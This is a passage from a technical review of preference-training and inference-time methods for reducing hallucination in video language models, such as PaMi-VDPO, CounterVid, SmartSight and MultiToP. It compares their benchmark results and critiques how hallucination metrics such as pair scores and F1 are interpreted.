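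u = β log [π_θ(y | x, V) / π_ref(y | x, V)] − β log [π_θ(y | x, V′) / π_ref(y | x, V′)]

and the loss for each example is −log σ(u), as in ordinary DPO.

Both terms contain the same answer, so the model gains nothing by learning a longer or more confident style. It can widen the margin only by responding differently to the two videos. No one has to label answers. But the margin also grows if the model makes the answer less likely with the altered video, so training could leave it less likely to confirm things that are true.

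The effect of the training depends a lot on how the clip is altered. Ding and colleagues tried several alterations on LLaVA-OneVision-7B, using about 10,000 examples. Drastic changes, such as substituting an unrelated video, taught the model little because it could tell the clips apart too easily. Using clips from elsewhere in the same video worked better. It raised the VideoHallucer score by 3.5 points, compared with 1.0 for playing the clip backwards, but lowered the average on the general benchmarks by 1.1 points.

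### Altered clips that still fit the answer

Ding and colleagues attribute the general decline to what they call false rejections. Reversing a clip changes the order of events but leaves objects in the same places, so it suits questions about what happened first but not questions about where an object is. When the carrot clip is reversed, "on a wooden board" is still the right answer to where the woman slices the carrot. Training on that pair makes the model less likely to give an answer that both clips support.

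PaMi-VDPO tests this explanation by training two models on 3,000 questions each, with shuffled frames as the altered video. One model's questions were about time, selected by GPT-4o, and the other's were random. The model trained on questions about time hallucinated less and kept its general ability, while the other got worse on the general benchmarks.

Sorting questions this way is expensive, so PaMi-VDPO (for "prompt-aware multi-instance") estimates which alterations matter during training. For each question, it makes two altered clips, usually one from elsewhere in the video and one with shuffled frames. It then runs the model on the original and on both altered clips, and measures how far each altered clip shifts the model's output probabilities. This distance, d_i, is a Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. The distances become weights that add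 up to 1:

a_i = exp(d_i) / Σ_j exp(d_j)

The full method replaces the second half of the margin with a weighted sum over the altered clips V_i:

u = β log [π_θ(y | x, V) / π_ref(y | x, V)] − β Σ_i a_i log [π_θ(y | x, V_i) / π_ref(y | x, V_i)]

Suppose the question is whether the woman slices the carrot before tipping it into the pot. If the shuffled clip has a distance of 0.5 and the other altered clip has a distance of 0.1, their weights are 0.60 and 0.40, so the other clip still has considerable influence.

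The weighting is mild. The divergence for a single token can't exceed 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2), so one clip can have at most twice the weight of the other unless the method sums the divergence over many tokens. The weights always add up to 1, so training pushes against both clips even when neither changes the answer. The method therefore reduces the influence of false rejections but can't discard them.

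Using two different clips seems to matter more than weighting them. Plain VDPO, which uses one altered clip, raised the VideoHallucer score by 2.6 points but lowered the general average by 1.1. Two equally weighted clips raised the VideoHallucer score by 4.6 points and the general average by 0.4, while the full method raised them by 5.3 and 1.2.

### Results on LLaVA-OneVision-7B

Ding and colleagues compared the full method with SFT, ordinary DPO and plain VDPO on the same examples. For ordinary DPO, they had the model answer questions about altered clips, and GPT-4o graded those answers against the reference without seeing the video. The table adds d′, which adjusts for how readily each model answers yes.

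| Training | Basic questions | Hallucinated questions | Both correct | d′ | General average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.1% | 60.8% | 48.5% | 1.27 | 67.0% |
| SFT | 85.1% | 61.1% | 50.1% | 1.32 | 68.0% |
| Ordinary DPO | 81.9% | 66.2% | 51.2% | 1.33 | 67.6% |
| Plain VDPO | 75.5% | 67.9% | 51.1% | 1.16 | 65.9% |
| PaMi-VDPO | 82.8% | 69.9% | 53.8% | 1.47 | 68.2% |

All four kinds of training reduced hallucination as measured by the pair score. But plain VDPO mostly made the model answer "no" more often. The model's accuracy rose 7.1 points on the hallucinated questions and fell 8.6 points on the basic ones, and its d′ fell along with its general accuracy. The apparent conflict between less hallucination and lower general accuracy may therefore come partly from the pair score.

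PaMi-VDPO also lost 1.3 points on basic questions. If the original model had only become cautious enough to lose those 1.3 points, it would have got about 63% of the hallucinated questions right, well below PaMi-VDPO's 69.9%. So the method probably improved the model's use of the video.

But that improvement explains little of the general gain. SFT on the same examples produced 1.0 of the 1.2 points. PaMi-VDPO scored 3.7 points higher than SFT on VideoHallucer pairs, but averaged only 0.2 points higher on the general benchmarks and scored 0.4 points lower on Video-MME.

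On EventHallusion, PaMi-VDPO did best on free descriptions, raising the score from 33.2% to 38.5%, while ordinary DPO lowered it to 31.7%. Ordinary DPO did slightly better on yes/no questions (69.9%, compared with 67.9% for PaMi-VDPO and 61.3% before training). In one video, a man is sleeping on a gym floor. The DPO model described a stretching routine, while the PaMi-VDPO model described someone lying down and resting, which GPT-4o accepted. That description also mentions an orange water bottle and a yellow snack packet, but GPT-4o's explanation of its verdict mentions only the man's rest.

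### Other models and an outside rerun

On another model, LongVA-7B, PaMi-VDPO raised the VideoHallucer score by 4.1 points and the general average by 2.1. Ordinary DPO raised them by 1.3 and 0.2, but d′ fell slightly, from 1.20 to 1.16. General accuracy can therefore rise while d′ falls.

Ding and colleagues also trained LLaVA-OneVision with ordinary DPO on the LLaVA-Hound preference pairs. The model's score on EventHallusion's yes/no questions rose by 5.3 points and its general average by 0.3. Training on these pairs therefore does not always cause the large losses that Huang and colleagues found on the same questions. Those losses may depend on the model or on how each group ran the training and tests.

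In *CounterVid*, Poppi, Uzkent and colleagues (2026) reran PaMi-VDPO on three newer models and got much less consistent results. The table shows the changes, in points.

| Model | VideoHallucer | EventHallusion |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | −1.9 | +7.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | +1.0 | −1.8 |
| InternVL3-9B | −3.9 | −6.0 |

Poppi and colleagues were testing a rival method, and their version of PaMi-VDPO paired computer-generated clips with cropped and shuffled copies. In the original PaMi-VDPO experiments, cropping and shuffling raised the VideoHallucer score by 4.1 points, so the choice of alterations alone doesn't explain the difference. The benefit may not carry over to stronger models or to computer-generated clips.

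### Three later methods

Altering real videos often introduces changes unrelated to the question. *No Place to Hide* (2026) makes a similar point about real preference pairs, which contain many unintended changes and need careful manual annotation. Poppi and colleagues generate their pairs instead. They start from one frame of a real video, have Claude propose several actions that could follow, and use image and video generators to make a three-second clip of each. The clips share a setting but show different actions, such as a bowl tipping over and spilling popcorn.

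The training method, MixDPO, adds the ordinary DPO loss to the VDPO loss and uses a clip of a different action as the altered video. People who reviewed 300 of the generated test examples judged 87.8% of the labels correct. The most common fault was that the intended action didn't happen.

The altered-video loss added little to scores on VideoHallucer and EventHallusion. Training on the answer pairs alone scored within about a point of MixDPO on both benchmarks for all three models. The video pairs helped more on a VidHalluc test of event order, where they added 2.7 points for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 5.3 for InternVL3-9B, but nothing for Qwen2.5-VL-3B.

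SmartSight involves no training. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) observed in *SmartSight* that a model often hallucinates when its attention collapses onto one frame or a stretch of video where little changes. The method therefore starts ten answers to each question, measures how evenly the model spreads its attention over the video during each, and completes only the one with the most even spread.

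*MultiToP* (Gao, Xing and colleagues, 2026), by contrast, changes what the language model receives. It freezes the video model and trains a small network to replace unreliable pieces of the model's visual input with a shared substitute. It trains this network on 3,000 LLaVA-Hound examples, mainly by making the reference answers more likely. Because this training targets correct answers directly, a rise in correctness is less surprising than it would be if the method only penalised hallucinations.

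The next table shows the change in points for each method. The last column gives the average change across the general tests in each paper. SmartSight's general tests are Video-MME and Video-MMMU (questions about educational videos), and MultiToP's are Video-MMMU and ActivityNet-QA. CounterVid's are Video-MME, two forms of NExT-QA and three of TempCompass. A dash means the paper doesn't report the test.

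| Method | Model | VideoHallucer | EventHallusion | General average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaMi-VDPO | LLaVA-OneVision-7B | +5.3 | +6.6 | +1.2 |
| PaMi-VDPO | LongVA-7B | +4.1 | +6.4 | +2.1 |
| SmartSight | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | – | +2.8 | +1.6 |
| SmartSight | Video-R1 | – | +2.9 | +1.9 |
| SmartSight | LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B | – | +2.4 | +3.2 |
| CounterVid | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | +2.0 | +5.0 | +0.9 |
| CounterVid | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | +1.6 | +2.4 | +0.9 |
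| CounterVid | InternVL3-9B | +4.3 | +9.1 | −0.5 |
| MultiToP | Video-LLaVA-7B | +7.7 | – | +4.4 |
| MultiToP | Qwen3-VL-4B | +9.9 | – | +0.8 |

Hallucination and general scores improved together in nine of the ten cases. The exception, InternVL3-9B, had the largest gain on EventHallusion. Its general average fell because it lost 7.2 points on a TempCompass task of matching captions to videos. It lost 6.0 points there even when trained on answer pairs alone, so the video pairs can't be the main cause of the drop.

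Some of the general gains are tiny. On Video-MMMU, which has 900 questions, MultiToP helped Qwen3-VL-4B answer five more correctly.

### Methods tested by their competitors

Nine out of ten is also a flattering count, because each row comes from the method's own developers. Sun and colleagues tested three comparison methods on the same models as SmartSight: DINO-HEAL (the frame-weighting method from *VidHalluc*), and TCD and VCD, which discount words that the model would also have predicted from a distorted video. In eight of the nine combinations of method and model, the EventHallusion and Video-MMMU scores moved in opposite directions, usually with EventHallusion rising. Several of the changes were under one point, but the pattern is hard to reconcile with a general rule that less hallucination brings more correctness.

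One plausible reason is that these methods suppress useful knowledge along with bad guesses. When a video is distorted, a model may predict a word from common word patterns or from learned facts about the subject. Questions about educational videos often require those facts.

*VADER* (Xing, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested two preference-trained versions of LLaVA-Video-7B alongside a training-free method, also called VADER. The version trained with RRPO gained 4.4 points on EventHallusion, but its VideoHallucer score fell by 0.1 and its average on three general benchmarks rose by only 0.2. With TPO, all three scores fell by 0.1 to 0.2 points. The VADER method raised them by 9.0, 7.3 and 1.5 points, respectively.

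SmartSight's results also depend on the benchmark. In the paper on their ViSSRes method, Gao and colleagues report that SmartSight raised LLaVA-NeXT-Video's EventHallusion score from 48.7% to 62.1% but halved its VideoHallucer score, from 38.0% to 19.1%. With SmartSight, the model answered yes far too rarely on VideoHallucer, a bias that would help on the many EventHallusion questions whose answer is no.

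### More coverage counted as less hallucination

Sun and colleagues also report that SmartSight reduced hallucination in free descriptions. They measured this with Vript-HAL, a benchmark that compares a model's description with a human-provided reference. Precision is the share of the description's content that matches the reference, and recall is the share of the reference that the description covers. The main score, F1, combines the two, so it can rise because a model says more.

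| Model | Precision, before → after SmartSight | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 75.0 → 73.8 | 35.6 → 38.5 | 47.9 → 50.0 |
| Video-R1 | 71.8 → 69.7 | 40.3 → 43.0 | 51.3 → 52.9 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B | 69.0 → 67.6 | 22.0 → 26.0 | 32.9 → 36.8 |

Precision fell for all three models. SmartSight made the descriptions more complete, but a slightly larger share of their content had no match in the reference. Some of that unmatched content may be true, but if hallucination means the share of unsupported claims, it seems to have increased slightly by these figures, whereas Sun and colleagues report a decrease.

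MultiToP did better on this benchmark. Precision rose from 54.0 to 68.3 for Video-LLaVA and from 63.0 to 70.7 for Qwen3-VL-4B, and recall rose as well. When Gao and colleagues trained the network for Video-LLaVA on ShareGPT4Video instead of LLaVA-Hound, F1 was higher (42.2, compared with 38.0), but accuracy on ActivityNet-QA was lower (46.1%, compared with 48.5%). The higher F1 came entirely from higher recall, since precision was slightly lower (67.1, compared with 68.3). The choice between F1 and precision therefore affects the conclusion again, because these results suggest a trade-off between hallucination and correctness only if F1 is the measure of hallucination.

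### Gains on free-text questions

ActivityNet-QA is the closest of these general tests to the GPT-judged scores reported for LLaVA-Hound-DPO. MultiToP and ViSSRes both report results on ActivityNet-QA and VideoHallucer. ViSSRes adds a small learned correction to the encoded video. The changes are in points.

| Method | Model | VideoHallucer | ActivityNet-QA |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiToP | Video-LLaVA-7B | +7.7 | +7.6 |
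| MultiToP | Qwen3-VL-4B | +9.9 | +1.0 |
| ViSSRes | Video-LLaVA-7B | +10.7 | +1.9 |
| ViSSRes | LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B | +0.3 | +0.6 |

Both scores rose in all four cases, but the size of one gain poorly predicts the size of the other. ViSSRes also raised EventHallusion scores by about 20 points on each of its two models, but raised ActivityNet-QA scores by less than 2 points. The one large gain on ActivityNet-QA may be partly due to the training data, since LLaVA-Hound includes videos from the same collection.

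CounterVid also reports results on open-ended NExT-QA questions, where MixDPO changed the three models' scores by +0.3, 0.0 and −0.2 points. InternVL3-9B, which lost 0.2 points, had gained 9.1 on EventHallusion.
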